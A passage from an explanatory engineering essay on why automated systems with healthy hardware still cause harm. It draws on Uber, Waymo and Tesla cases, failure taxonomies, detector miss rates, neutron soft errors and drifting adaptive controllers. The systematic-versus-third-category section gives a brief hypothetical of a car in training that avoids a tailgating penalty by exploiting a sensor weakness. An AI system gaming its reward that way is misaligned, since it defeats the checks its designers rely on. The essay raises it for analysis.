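The car was travelling at about 44 miles an hour, or 20 metres a second, so the first detection came about 110 metres before the impact. A car braking hard from that speed, at 7 metres per second squared, stops in about 28 metres.

The unstable classification was a performance insufficiency. The system never classified her as a pedestrian, and it kept changing its classification even though the object stayed the same.

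But the changing labels led to a collision mostly because of how the system was specified. It discarded an object's tracking history whenever the classification changed, so with each new label it had to start again in predicting where she was going. If it had kept the history, the labels would have mattered much less, because an object moving steadily across the road is worth braking for whatever it is. The developers also hadn't designed the system to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Finally, they had built in a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, to avoid violent braking at false alarms. The delay began 1.2 seconds before impact, so the car began to slow down and sound a warning only 0.2 seconds before it hit her.

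The two kinds of insufficiency can be hard to tell apart. Salay and colleagues take up an earlier suggestion that some perception may be "inherently unspecifiable", and ask what the specification for recognising a pedestrian would be. An engineer can write down part of it, for instance that a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall. If nobody can write down the rest, it is hard to say whether a system missed a pedestrian because its specification was incomplete or because its performance fell short of the specification.

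An operator sat behind the wheel to catch such errors. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was her failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate safety procedures and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors. In ISO's terms her inattention was indirect misuse, which did not change the software's behaviour but removed the safeguard against its errors.

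Again, there was no failure for a hardware calculation to count. The radar and the lidar had both detected her more than five seconds ahead, and the computer ran its program.

### School buses, floods and construction zones

On 20 August 2025 Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, released a new version of its driving software. Some cars running it stopped or were stopping for a school bus with flashing red lights, then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator. The software already had features to keep the car out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles, and they had not produced this behaviour before. The August release changed how the software predicted what other road users intended to do. After that, it sometimes calculated that a car yielding to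 a school bus was in the bus's way and should move.

The specification had apparently always lacked a rule that waiting for a school bus takes priority over clearing its path. A change elsewhere in the software exposed this gap. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations and no collisions, and reported that the sensors remained "fully functional" as the cars drove past the buses.

The filing covers 3,067 vehicles, and an estimated 100% of them have the defect. This is typical of a design problem, whereas worn parts affect only a few cars in a fleet at any one time. A hardware calculation would have rated every car with the defective software as healthy.

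Waymo finished installing a fix on 17 November 2025. A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to determine whether the fix was adequate, because most of the school bus incidents had happened after Waymo reported the installation complete (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, 2026). Waymo said it had significantly improved the behaviour and had received no citations since March 2026.

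At least one of the later incidents had a different cause, though again no camera or processor failed. NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, that stopped for a bus on 12 January 2026 and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. ISO includes remote assistance in the scope of SOTIF when it can affect a vehicle's decisions, so the assistant's wrong answer belongs in the same analysis as a wrong output from the software.

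Two further recalls show the difference between detecting a hazard and responding to it correctly. On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross and slowed down, but drove into it anyway. As an immediate remedy, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to restrict the conditions in which its cars may operate. This reduces exposure to the triggering condition, a flooded road with a higher speed limit, but the driving software is unchanged and the insufficiency remains until a permanent remedy is ready.

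The construction-zone recall is less clear-cut. On 18 May 2026, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes with active roadworks. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) gives the cause as wrongly prioritising the avoidance of other hazards "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first would be a decision-making error and the second a perception error, and Waymo did not separate them.

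Independent hardware failures could not plausibly have affected seven cars in one region in one day. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles. Suppose each had a dangerous failure rate of 10 FIT (10⁻⁸ per hour), the usual ceiling for ASIL D, and drove around the clock. The fleet would accumulate 3,871 × 24 ≈ 93,000 hours a day, and the expected number of dangerous failures would be 93,000 × 10⁻⁸, or a little under 0.001 a day, which is about one every three years. Seven cars running the same software, however, could easily produce seven such events in a day if they encountered similar roadworks.

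Waymo updated the software in June. In November, after further incidents, California barred its cars from freeways and the company stopped freeway driving across the US. It then filed two more recalls, as The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026) reported, one for driving in closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a police officer directs traffic by hand. The second followed a collision in which something had briefly blocked the officer from view. Waymo maintains that its cars cause far fewer injuries than comparable human drivers. This is compatible with the recalls, since a system can have several serious insufficiencies and still crash less often than people do.

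### Driving into the sun

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) relies on cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) summarises an investigation into nine crashes, one of them fatal, in conditions such as glare and airborne dust. Tesla had added software meant to detect when the cameras' view has deteriorated. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software either did not detect the problem or did not warn the driver until immediately before impact. In the additional crashes NHTSA found during the review, the system had also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

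NHTSA has not reached a final finding. In March 2026 it upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles according to Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026). Tesla concluded that a later update to the detection software might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA suspects that it has not heard of every crash, because limits in Tesla's data and labelling kept the company from identifying them consistently.

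If the allegations hold up, two insufficiencies combined: glare reduced what the cameras could capture, and the software that should have detected this did not do so in time. ISO's example of this sort of multiple failure is a car whose steering function goes wrong while its driver-monitoring camera fails to detect that the driver is inattentive. In a fault tree, the two insufficiencies would sit under an AND gate.

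Tesla's detection software resembles a self-test, but a diagnostic coverage figure for it could describe only how well it finds dead image sensors, not how well it recognises fog. A hardware calculation for any of these cars would have counted a broken camera but not a low sun.

In July 2026, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla, among other questions, which conditions of reduced visibility the system cannot recognise. A manufacturer can answer such a question with the known hazardous scenarios, if it has looked for them, but not with the unknown ones.

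### How common is it?

These cases prove that equipment sometimes causes harm when no part is broken, but they are a poor guide to how often. This is because software recalls, by definition, record software problems, while a company that owns its whole fleet can replace a broken sensor in the depot without a recall.

California required companies testing automated cars to report each time the system or its driver ended automated driving because of a problem. In *Hands Off the Wheel in Autonomous Vehicles?*, Banerjee and colleagues (2018) analysed 5,328 of these disengagements over about 1.1 million miles, in reports dating back to 2014. They attributed 64% to the machine-learning systems for perception and for decision and control.

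This suggests that broken hardware was a minority cause in those test cars, but the figure has serious limits. The companies wrote the descriptions themselves, in varying detail, and the researchers had to infer causes from them. The 64% also counts every disengagement equally, however dangerous, and most would not have led to a crash. The cars were prototypes from nearly a decade ago. It would be a mistake to apply the percentage to a 2026 robotaxi or to multiply a hardware failure rate by it.

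Even a recall filing does not always separate perception errors from planning errors. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, Waymo attributed a series of collisions with chains and gates to how the system had detected the object or how it had responded, so anyone counting the two kinds of error separately would have to guess.

### A systematic failure or a third category?

Engineers disagree about whether a functional insufficiency is a systematic failure, like the misplaced decimal point, or a third category, separate from random and systematic failures.

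Salay and colleagues lean towards the first view on learned components. They accept that machine learning brings its own faults, for example in the training set or the learning algorithm. But they argue that such a fault can only make the component give a wrong output for some inputs, and most software failures already take that form. They therefore see no need for a new kind of failure analysis. Similarly, if a car in training learned to avoid a penalty for tailgating by exploiting a weakness in its distance sensor, they would attribute the behaviour to a fault in the reward.

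IEC 61508 gives fairly good support for treating a learned model's errors as systematic failures. A frozen model repeats its error whenever it is given the same picture, and fixing the error means retraining the model or redesigning the system around it, which fits the definition of a systematic failure. The IEC's notes also give mistakes in the safety requirements as an example of a cause, which would cover the Warsaw accident. And because IEC 61508 has only two classes of failure, random hardware and systematic, any failure that did not come from physical degradation has to count as systematic.

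The IEC 61508 definition of "failure" is weak because it depends on a "required" function. If the requirement is "stop the machine when a person enters", the guard has failed, but if it is "unlock the reversers when both legs are compressed", the A320 did not fail. The definition covers the specification gap only if "required" means what safety needed, not what somebody wrote down. The note about mistaken requirements implies the broader meaning, but a developer whose product has passed every test against its written requirements has a reason to prefer the narrower one.

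ISO 26262 gives a different result, because its current definition of failure requires an abnormal condition. The A320's logic and Uber's one-second delay, which the developers had added on purpose, were both in their normal condition. Under this definition, neither was a failure of any kind, including a systematic one.

Performance insufficiencies are harder to classify. A camera with a range of 80 metres that sees 80 metres is in its normal condition. ISO goes further in a note to the SOTIF standard, which describes intended behaviour as what the developer considers nominal given "capability limitations due to inherent characteristics of the components and technology used". Read literally, this would allow a developer who knows that a model misses one person in ten thousand to treat the misses as nominal. They would then not count as failures, because no intended behaviour would have ended.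 This is a good argument for having a separate term, because without one there could be no word for a known danger.

The case for a third category is weaker if it rests on the environment, because ordinary bugs need a triggering condition just as insufficiencies do. One example is a program that cannot handle 29 February. Whether a fix is permanent is a somewhat better distinction. Correcting a decimal point removes that fault for good, but making a guard more sensitive usually causes more needless stoppages, and the guard will still miss somebody eventually. IEC's definition assumes that a change can eliminate the cause, but for a camera in thick fog, the only such change may be a different sensor, which has limits of its own.

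ISO accepts that one "could interpret" functional insufficiencies as systematic faults rather than as a third category. Its reason for having a separate standard is that the measures against them are different. This is probably the most sensible position, because it sorts problems by what engineers have to do about them and does not depend on a definition of failure that changed between two editions of ISO 26262.

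The event stays out of the failure-rate sum under either classification, so the choice mainly affects who has to address the problem. A carmaker that decides a missed pedestrian is not a failure still has to address it under ISO 21448 if it claims to follow that standard. If a maker of factory guards decides that a missed person is not a failure, IEC 61508's rules for design errors no longer apply to the event, and neither does ISO 21448, which covers only road vehicles.

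## What makes a trained model wrong while its hardware is healthy?

When the machine guard misses a person although nothing is broken, the cause lies in how its recognition program was made. No programmer described what a person looks like. The developers collected pictures of the factory floor, labelled each one "person" or "nobody there", and ran a training algorithm. The algorithm adjusted the program's parameters, often millions of numbers, until its answers mostly agreed with the labels. In symbols, training searches for a function f that keeps the average penalty over n examples low:

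(1/n) Σᵢ L(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its label, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer.

Training examples take the place of a specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) points out that nobody can collect data for every possible input, so "this specification will always be incomplete". For inputs outside the examples, developers rely on similar inputs getting similar answers, so a picture that resembles several pictures of people should get the answer "person". This works often enough to make machine learning useful, but the resemblance a model learns may not be the one people had in mind. One program meant to tell bears from dogs used snow in the background as evidence of a bear.

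A model can also fail on rare cases because training minimises its average error. Suppose the training set has 100,000 pictures of people, and in ten of them the person wears overalls the colour of the stacked boxes. A model that misses those ten people and finds everybody else is wrong on only one example in 10,000, so correcting it would barely reduce the average error. According to the National Academies, statistical learning tends to sacrifice accuracy on rare cases for accuracy on common ones. More data doesn't necessarily help, and ISO/IEC warns that further examples of familiar cases can steer a model away from "less frequent, but still real, behaviours". Wrong labels also cause errors, and some pictures are too dark or foggy for anyone to label reliably.

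### The failure probability

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same picture, so any randomness in its errors has to come from the pictures. Pai defines the failure probability on this basis. Let g(x) be the correct answer for input x, and let P(x) be the probability that x is the next input. Then

p = Σₓ 1[f(x) ≠ g(x)] · P(x)

The indicator 1[…] equals one if the model's answer is wrong and zero if it is right. The formula adds up the probabilities of all the inputs that the model gets wrong. For continuous inputs, an integral replaces the sum. Pai includes every wrong answer as a failure. For the guard, only misses are dangerous, so the indicator should be zero for false alarms, just as the PFH excludes safe failures.

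Nobody can calculate this sum exactly. Even a small greyscale camera, with 640 by 480 pixels and 256 shades, can produce 256³⁰⁷²⁰⁰ different pictures, a number with about 740,000 digits. Both factors are also unknown, because the indicator requires the right answer for every picture and P(x) requires knowing what will appear in front of the camera. Pai treats a careful description of P(x) as a key part of defining the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work.

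### The guard's other failure rate

Suppose that people walk up to the fictional machine ten times an hour, and that the guard misses one entry in 10,000. With all its parts in order, it then misses

10 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻³ people per hour

or about one every six weeks if the machine runs around the clock. The hardware calculation gave 2 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, or one in about 570 years. The healthy guard's rate is 5,000 times as high, and adding the two gives 1.0002 × 10⁻³, so the hardware hardly affects the total. A guard that finds 99.99% of people sounds excellent, but 10⁻³ per hour is a hundred times the upper limit for SIL 1. To match the hardware figure, the model could miss no more than 2 × 10⁻⁸ of entries, or one in 50 million.

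The comparison slightly understates the risk from the hardware, because a welded relay leaves everyone unprotected until somebody repairs it, while a miss affects only one entry. If the workers report the guard the first time the machine fails to stop, each hardware failure also exposes only one person, and the factor of 5,000 is still correct. For hardware failures to expose as many people as misses do, each failure would have to go unnoticed for 5,000 entries, which is 500 hours or about three weeks.

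### The same model in another factory

Now suppose every miss has the same cause. One entry in 10,000 is by a worker in box-coloured overalls. The guard always misses workers in these overalls and never misses anyone else. All the nonzero terms in the sum then come from pictures of those overalls, and the probabilities of those pictures add up to 10⁻⁴.

If the company issues the overalls to a tenth of its workforce, and those workers walk in as often as everyone else, p rises to 0.1 and the guard misses one person an hour, a thousand times as many as before. In a factory without such overalls, the same guard would miss nobody. The program is identical in all three cases, no part has aged, and the PFH is still 2 × 10⁻⁷. Like the failure rate of ordinary software, the miss rate depends on both the program and its environment.

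Engineers can correct a hardware failure rate for a hotter factory because they have data on how heat affects each type of part. No handbook has a correction factor for how a trained model's error rate changes when workers wear overalls.

The general name for this problem is distribution shift, a mismatch between the data used in training and the data a system meets in use. The National Academies describe three causes:

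- The training data may cover part of the operational design domain poorly, for example if nobody took pictures of the factory floor in low winter sun.
- Developers may have trained on simulated pictures because real ones of rare, dangerous situations are hard to get.
- The mix of situations may change so that rare cases become common, as with the overalls. This often happens when a hospital uses a medical imaging system trained on the patients of a university hospital, and its own patients are, say, mostly military veterans.

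Any of these can make a test result misleading. A miss rate measured on test pictures applies only where the mix of people, clothes and lighting is roughly the same as in those pictures.

### How this differs from an ordinary bug

ISO/IEC lists five problems in verifying and validating systems that use AI: no specification written in advance, difficulty separating particular behaviours, limited test coverage, a "non-predictable nature", and long-term drift. Ordinary software has some of these problems too, but they are usually much worse in a trained model.

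A reviewer can compare ordinary software's code with the requirement, but can only compare a trained model's answers with labels. Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) warn in *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* that what designers wanted may differ from "what the model actually learned". The developers of the bear detector, for example, could have checked every label and found nothing wrong.

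Errors are also hard to trace, because no single line of code is at fault. If the guard misses a person, thousands or millions of parameters contributed to the answer, and none is wrong on its own. Researchers have methods for showing which parts of a picture influenced a network. One such method, applied to a network trained to steer a car, highlighted lane markings, road edges and parked cars, which is reassuring. But Mohseni and colleagues cautioned that nobody had proved these methods complete, and that developers used them mainly to improve networks rather than to support safety assessments.

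ISO/IEC's phrase "non-predictable nature" fits even a frozen model, which is deterministic, because nobody can reliably tell what the model will answer to a new picture without running it, and a very similar picture may get a different answer. The National Academies report that people have fooled vision systems in the real world with stickers and other modifications. On RobustBench, a benchmark for resistance to such attacks, the best systems had not got much above 70% accuracy by 2025. An attacker looks for the most damaging change, so this figure is a poor guide to accuracy under ordinary camera noise, but it does show that a model can be right about one picture and wrong about a very similar one.

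This makes determinism less useful in practice, because a camera rarely takes exactly the same picture twice. The guard may miss a worker in one picture and find him in the next, or miss him in both. Any calculation that uses the model's error rate therefore has to account for how often errors occur in successive pictures.

A trained model may also give a wrong answer with high confidence. Many networks give each answer a score that looks like the probability that the answer is right. Mohseni and colleagues note that these scores tend to be too high, and that a network can give a wrong answer a high score when its inputs differ from the training data. A broken sensor often produces an impossible reading, which reveals the fault. But a network that misses a person can report "nobody there" with 99% confidence, just as it could if nobody were there, so the output doesn't reveal the error.

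Finally, repairs can introduce new errors. A programmer can often correct a misplaced decimal point by changing only one line. To fix the problem with the overalls, the guard's developers would add more pictures of them and retrain the model. But the same parameters determine the model's answers to all pictures, so retraining can change answers that were right. Suppose the old model missed ten people in a test of 100,000, and the new one finds nine of them but misses five others. The new model is better overall because it misses six people instead of ten, but the old guard would have protected five of those six.

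Engineers can often argue that most of the old test results still apply after a small change to ordinary software. But a retrained model computes a different function, so the old results are evidence about a model that is no longer in use.

### Rain, fog and unfamiliar objects

An experiment by Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, indicates how much a detector's errors depend on conditions. They trained a large version of the object detector YOLOv12 on driving pictures from the BDD100K dataset. They then tested it on a separate set of 10,000 pictures, labelled by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the people in them it found.

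| Conditions | People | Found | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 24,650 | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 4,242 | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rainy, night | 375 | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 17 | 23% |

Herd and colleagues give 25% for fog because their method combines small counts with a neutral starting assumption. Twenty-two people are too few for a precise figure either way. Even if each sighting were independent, the 95% range would run from about 8% to 45%. That whole range is well below the 65% for all conditions together, so the drop is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

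The 65% applies to people in single pictures, so it is not a car's chance of noticing a pedestrian. A car takes many pictures of the same person as it approaches and may have other sensors. The differences between conditions are more informative than the rates themselves.

The detector's miss rate was highest in fog, but fog accounted for only 17 of the 8,549 misses (0.2%). Most misses happened in more common conditions because most of the pictures came from them. Improving the detector in fog would therefore barely change its overall score. But if a fifth of the people it had to find were in fog at dawn or dusk, and it still found only 23% of them, its overall miss rate would rise from 35% to about 43%.

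Some conditions are so rare that a test reveals almost nothing about how well a detector handles them. One test set had a single truck in fog at night, and the detector missed it. Dividing detections by trucks gives a detection rate of 0%, while *CUBICS* estimates 33% and marks the figure as highly uncertain. The second estimate is more sensible, but an engineer would still need many more such trucks to measure the rate reliably.

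A trained model can also be wrong about objects that were absent from its training data. The National Academies point out that vehicles, robots and medical systems often work in "open worlds", where they will meet new kinds of object even within their operational design domain. To recognise that an object is new, a network has to represent it differently from the objects it already knows, but training only develops the features needed for the training task. If a new object differs from familiar ones only in ways that didn't matter in training, the network may treat it as familiar. For example, if everyone in the guard's training pictures stood upright, the network may lack a feature that helps it recognise a person crawling under a sheet of cardboard, and it may classify him as a box.

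### How often is the hardware to blame?

A trained model can also be wrong because of a hardware fault. Neutrons produced by cosmic rays sometimes flip a bit in a chip, which corrupts a calculation without damaging the chip. Engineers call this a soft error. It is a random hardware failure, so it belongs in the failure-rate spreadsheet.

Rech Junior, Malde and colleagues measured how often this happens in Google's Coral, a small, low-power chip for running neural networks (*High Energy and Thermal Neutrons Sensitivity of Google Tensor Processing Units*, 2022). They ran networks on it in a neutron beam for more than 241 hours, equivalent to over 30 million years of natural exposure, and looked for silent errors, which change the output without warning. Multiplying their results by the natural sea-level rate of 13 neutrons per square centimetre per hour gives the failure rates.

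For MobileDet, an object-detection network, this comes to about 713 FIT. Only 4.73% of the silent errors changed what the network detected or shifted an object's detected position a long way, which leaves about 34 FIT. For ResNet-50, which classifies whole pictures, the figures are about 219 FIT, 0.11% and 0.24 FIT. (The paper's text gives about 270 FIT for ResNet-50, which doesn't match its own measurement.) Most of the errors were tiny. In a separate test of the chip's basic operation, 91% of the silent errors changed a value by exactly one on a scale from 0 to 255.

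These rates are significant for hardware safety, where the usual limit for ASIL D is 10 FIT. *Neutrons Sensitivity of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies on EdgeAI Accelerators* (Bodmann, Saveriano and colleagues, 2024) reports up to 176 FIT for learned controllers of simulated robots on the same chip, of which 114 were silent errors and 62 were crashes.

Neutrons cause far fewer errors than models make on healthy hardware. If MobileDet processed one picture per second, a rate of 34 FIT would mean that neutrons changed its result on about one picture in 100 billion. The detector in *CUBICS* missed about one person in three on healthy hardware.

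*Vision Transformer Reliability Evaluation on the Coral Edge TPU* (Coelho, Bodmann and colleagues, 2025) allows a closer comparison because it reports accuracies for the irradiated networks. The two standard models sorted small pictures into 100 categories with accuracies of 93% and 97%. At one picture per second, the better model makes 108 mistakes an hour with no fault in the hardware. If soft errors changed its answer at a pessimistic rate of 10,000 FIT, more than ten times the rate of all silent errors in MobileDet, they would cause one mistake every 100,000 hours. The model would make about ten million times as many on healthy hardware.

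The more accurate model also had more than five times the soft-error rate of the other, mainly because it is larger. An engineer who compared only these rates would choose the model with 93% accuracy, which makes more than twice as many mistakes as the larger one.

Even when a soft error occurs in every run, it can lower a model's accuracy by less than the model's own mistakes do. *Global Clipper* (Sved, Paulitsch and colleagues, 2024) simulated such errors by flipping one of the most significant bits each time a network processed a picture. For one detector tested on driving pictures, flips in the model's parameters lowered a standard accuracy score by 5.3 points, from 86.9 to 81.6 out of 100. Without any faults, the model was already 13.1 points short of a perfect score. Adding a protection that sets abnormal values to zero brought the score back to 86.9, which is as much as protection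 against hardware faults can be expected to do.

The share of soft errors that matter varies widely between chips and networks. In *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022) found that when YOLOv3, an earlier relative of YOLOv12, ran on a large graphics processor, 21% to 27% of silent errors changed its detections. They published only relative failure rates, to protect commercial information, so nobody can compare how often these errors occur with how often the model makes ordinary mistakes.

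They also found that error-correcting memory mostly removed errors that would have done no harm. With an older detector, YOLOv1, 8% of silent errors changed the result when the correction was off, and 61% did when it was on. Correcting a high share of bit flips therefore doesn't imply an equally large reduction in wrong detections.

### Scoring a fault when the healthy answer is wrong

To decide whether a fault matters, researchers usually compare the network's output with what the same network produces without the fault, often called the "golden" output. *Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (2025) describes a typical procedure. The researchers run a picture through a simulated chip once without faults and once with a flipped bit, and count the fault as critical if the classification changes. One of their networks, which reads handwritten digits, is 96.9%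 accurate, so about three in every hundred golden outputs are wrong.

This leads to some odd scores:

| Without the fault | With the fault | Score | Real effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Not critical | None |
| Right | Wrong | Critical | Harmful |
| Wrong | Right | Critical | Helpful |
| Wrong | Same wrong answer | Not critical | None, but the answer is still wrong |

A hardware fault can improve a model's performance. In *Evaluation of Single Event Effect on RK3588 Neural Processing Unit*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) recorded 14,018 soft errors in a neutron beam. Nearly all of them changed recognition accuracy or processing time, and some of those changes were improvements.

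Wrong golden outputs hardly affect the result for the digit reader, but they matter much more for a detector that misses a third of the people in its pictures. If a flipped bit made the machine guard detect a worker in box-coloured overalls, this method would count the flip as a critical fault even though it corrected the output.

Using the correct labels helps only if the researchers also record the direction of each change. *Evaluating Different Fault Injection Abstractions on the Assessment of DNN SW Hardening* (2024) includes a measure of how much accuracy the faults cost:

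(accuracy without faults − accuracy with faults) / accuracy without faults

Both accuracies are measured against the labels, but faults that correct errors offset faults that cause them. A model that is right 60% of the time with or without faults scores zero, the same as a perfect model that faults never affect. Sved and colleagues count misses and false alarms separately, but they flag any difference from the fault-free run, so a fault that corrects a miss still counts against the hardware.

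A better test would use the labels to sort every pair of runs into the four rows of the table. This takes more work because somebody has to label every picture, whereas a golden output is available for any picture without this labeling. Labels can also be wrong, but their errors don't come from the model.

The golden output is a reasonable reference for calculating a failure rate, which only measures how often the hardware changes the answer. But "not critical" doesn't mean that the output was safe. If the guard misses a worker both with and without a flipped bit, the fault made no difference, but the machine is still running with him next to it.

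## What changes when the controller goes on learning in service?

The machine guard's recognition program is frozen. As long as nothing changes in the factory, a test from Monday is still evidence on Friday.

A periodically retrained model is a series of frozen models, so its behaviour changes only when the developers release a new version, which they can test first. A new release can still be worse in some respect, as Waymo's was around school buses, but engineers looking for the cause know when the change happened and can compare the two versions.

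An adaptive controller changes its own parameters while it works, sometimes many times a second. Its parameters have no release date, and nobody tests each new set of values before the controller uses it. A controller is adaptive only if it keeps learning in service, however it was first trained. Reinforcement learning, for example, trains a controller by trial and error, with a numerical reward for good results, but if the training stops before delivery, the product is an ordinary frozen model.

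Engineers accept this difficulty because the equipment itself can change. In *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, Bosworth describes an aircraft lost in 1984 after its wings swept to a new angle without the matching transfer of fuel. Its control system could not handle the resulting change in stability. A controller that adjusted itself might have kept the aircraft flying.

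A frozen model in service is at least the version that the engineers tested. If the controller goes on learning, the safety argument loses this last fixed point, because the tests describe the product only as it was on delivery. ISO/IEC warn that continuous improvement of a model undermines its verification and validation, because its behaviour "progressively moves away from the rigorously tested" behaviour. EU machinery law now has separate rules for safety components with self-evolving behaviour.

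### A controller that drifts into instability

A small example shows how an adaptive controller can become dangerous although every part meets its specification. A motor holds a machine table in position. Let y be the table's distance from its target in millimetres, u the speed at which the motor moves it, and d a steady drift of 1 mm per second, perhaps from a slipping belt. Control engineers call the equipment under control the plant, and this one obeys

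dy/dt = u + d, with d = 1

The controller pushes against the error in proportion to its size, u = −ky. The number k is the gain. Nobody knows in advance how strong the correction should be, so the controller raises the gain as long as it sees an error:

dk/dt = y²

The rule works when there is no drift (d = 0). The derivative of y² + k² is then 2y(−ky) + 2ky² = 0, so y² + k² stays constant and the initial error limits how far the gain can rise. If the table starts 1 mm off target with a gain of zero, the error shrinks to zero and the gain levels off at 1.

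With the drift, the error never reaches zero. The motor has to push back at 1 mm per second forever, and under u = −ky it does so only if some error remains. The error settles near y = 1/k. Substituting this into the adaptation rule gives

dk/dt ≈ 1/k², so k³ ≈ 3t and k ≈ (3t)^(1/3)

This approximation assumes that the error settles much faster than the gain changes. It is poor for the first few seconds, while k is small, and very good after that. If the table starts on target with a gain of zero, the approximation shifts the times below by only a few seconds.

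The gain grows more and more slowly but never stops. This would be harmless if the motor reacted instantly, but suppose that the sensor, computer and motor together take τ = 0.1 seconds. The motor then corrects the position that the table had a tenth of a second ago, and with a high gain it overshoots. To find the limit, suppose the table swings as y = sin ωt around its average position. The delayed correction is −k sin(ωt − ωτ). If ωτ = π/2, this equals k cos ωt, which is exactly the motion needed to keep the swing going when k = ω. The limit is therefore

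k = π/(2τ) ≈ 15.7

Below this gain, swings die out. Above it, they grow.

| Time since start | Gain k | Error (mm) | Longest delay the loop could tolerate (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 seconds | 5 | 0.20 | 0.31 |
| 5.6 minutes | 10 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 18.8 minutes | 15 | 0.067 | 0.105 |
| 21.5 minutes | 15.7 | 0.064 | 0.10 |

For more than 21 minutes the table gets steadily closer to its target. An operator who watched only the error would conclude that the controller was improving, but the last column shows its safety margin shrinking toward zero. Once the gain passes 15.7, a ripple of a thousandth of a millimetre grows to about a millimetre in less than 90 seconds. Larger swings also raise the gain faster, which makes the swings grow even faster.

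Nothing has broken, and the software follows its two equations exactly. If the hardware had a dangerous failure rate of 1,000 FIT, the chance of such a failure in those 21.5 minutes would be about one in 2.8 million. The instability is certain, but the failure-rate spreadsheet does not include it.

### Three ways to stop the drift

A dead zone turns off learning while the error is small. With a dead zone of 0.1 mm, the table's gain stops rising at 10, where the error has fallen to 0.1 mm. A leakage term, such as the −0.001k in dk/dt = y² − 0.001k, makes the gain decay slowly. The gain then settles at 10, where 1/k² = 0.001k. A gain limit caps the gain at 10 directly.

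| Safeguard | Gain with d = 1 | Largest steady drift it can handle (mm per second) | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dead zone of 0.1 mm | 10 | 1.57 | The controller ignores small errors, including ones it should correct |
| Leakage of 0.001k | 10 | 1.97 | The controller forgets what it learned |
| Gain limit of 10 | 10 | Any, if the motor is strong enough | The controller cannot use a higher gain when it needs one |

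The dead zone depends on a guess about the drift. If the drift doubles to 2 mm per second, the error doesn't fall to 0.1 mm until the gain reaches 20, and by then the table is unstable. Leakage has a slightly higher threshold but fails in the same way. Leakage also lowers the gain when there is no drift. After an hour, a gain of 10 falls to about 0.27, and when the drift returns, the table moves about 1 mm off target, ten times the settled error, before the controller relearns.

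The gain limit is the easiest safeguard to defend, but it can block the adaptation that justified the controller. If the motor lost half its strength, a gain of 20 would become safe and would bring the error back to 0.1 mm, but the limit would hold the gain at 10 and leave an error of 0.2 mm. All three safeguards also depend on knowing the delay. If the delay rose to 0.16 seconds, even a gain of 10 would be slightly too high.

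### The Rohrs counterexample

In the late 1970s, control theorists proved that several adaptive controllers were stable. Their proofs assumed that the designer knew certain facts about the structure of the plant, much as the calculation for the table without drift assumes no delay. Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1985), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, tested what happens when those assumptions fail. They simulated a controller with two adjustable parameters running a simple plant. The designer's model of the plant omitted some fast, heavily damped behaviour, as every practical model does.

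When the command included a rapid oscillation at 16.1 radians per second, the frequency at which the plant's response lags by half a cycle, the system became unstable. It stayed stable with a slightly larger oscillation at 8 radians per second. With a steady command and a disturbance at 8 radians per second, the output appeared to settle, but one parameter kept drifting until the controller became unstable. A constant disturbance also eventually made the controller unstable, even though it only had to hold the output at zero.

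Making the disturbance smaller only postponed the instability. Rohrs and colleagues found that the time to instability is inversely proportional to the square of the disturbance that remains at the output. The same relationship holds for the machine table, which becomes unstable after 1,292/d² seconds, where d is the drift in mm per second. A drift of 0.1 mm per second takes about 36 hours to cause instability, and a drift of 0.01 mm per second takes five months.

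In an earlier version of the paper, Rohrs and colleagues (1983) concluded that existing adaptive algorithms "cannot be used with confidence in practical designs". By 1985 they had limited this conclusion to the algorithms as published, and suggested using them only with "safety nets" such as a switch to a backup controller known to be stable.

The journal printed a reply by Karl Johan Åström, a leading figure in adaptive control, who accepted the simulations but explained them differently. A steady command contains only enough information to determine one parameter. If the controller adjusts two, a line of combinations fits equally well, and disturbances push the controller along it. A command that varies slowly and strongly enough would determine both. If the command does not vary, the controller can add small test movements or stop adapting, following what Åström called the common-sense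 rule "don't fit a model to bad data".

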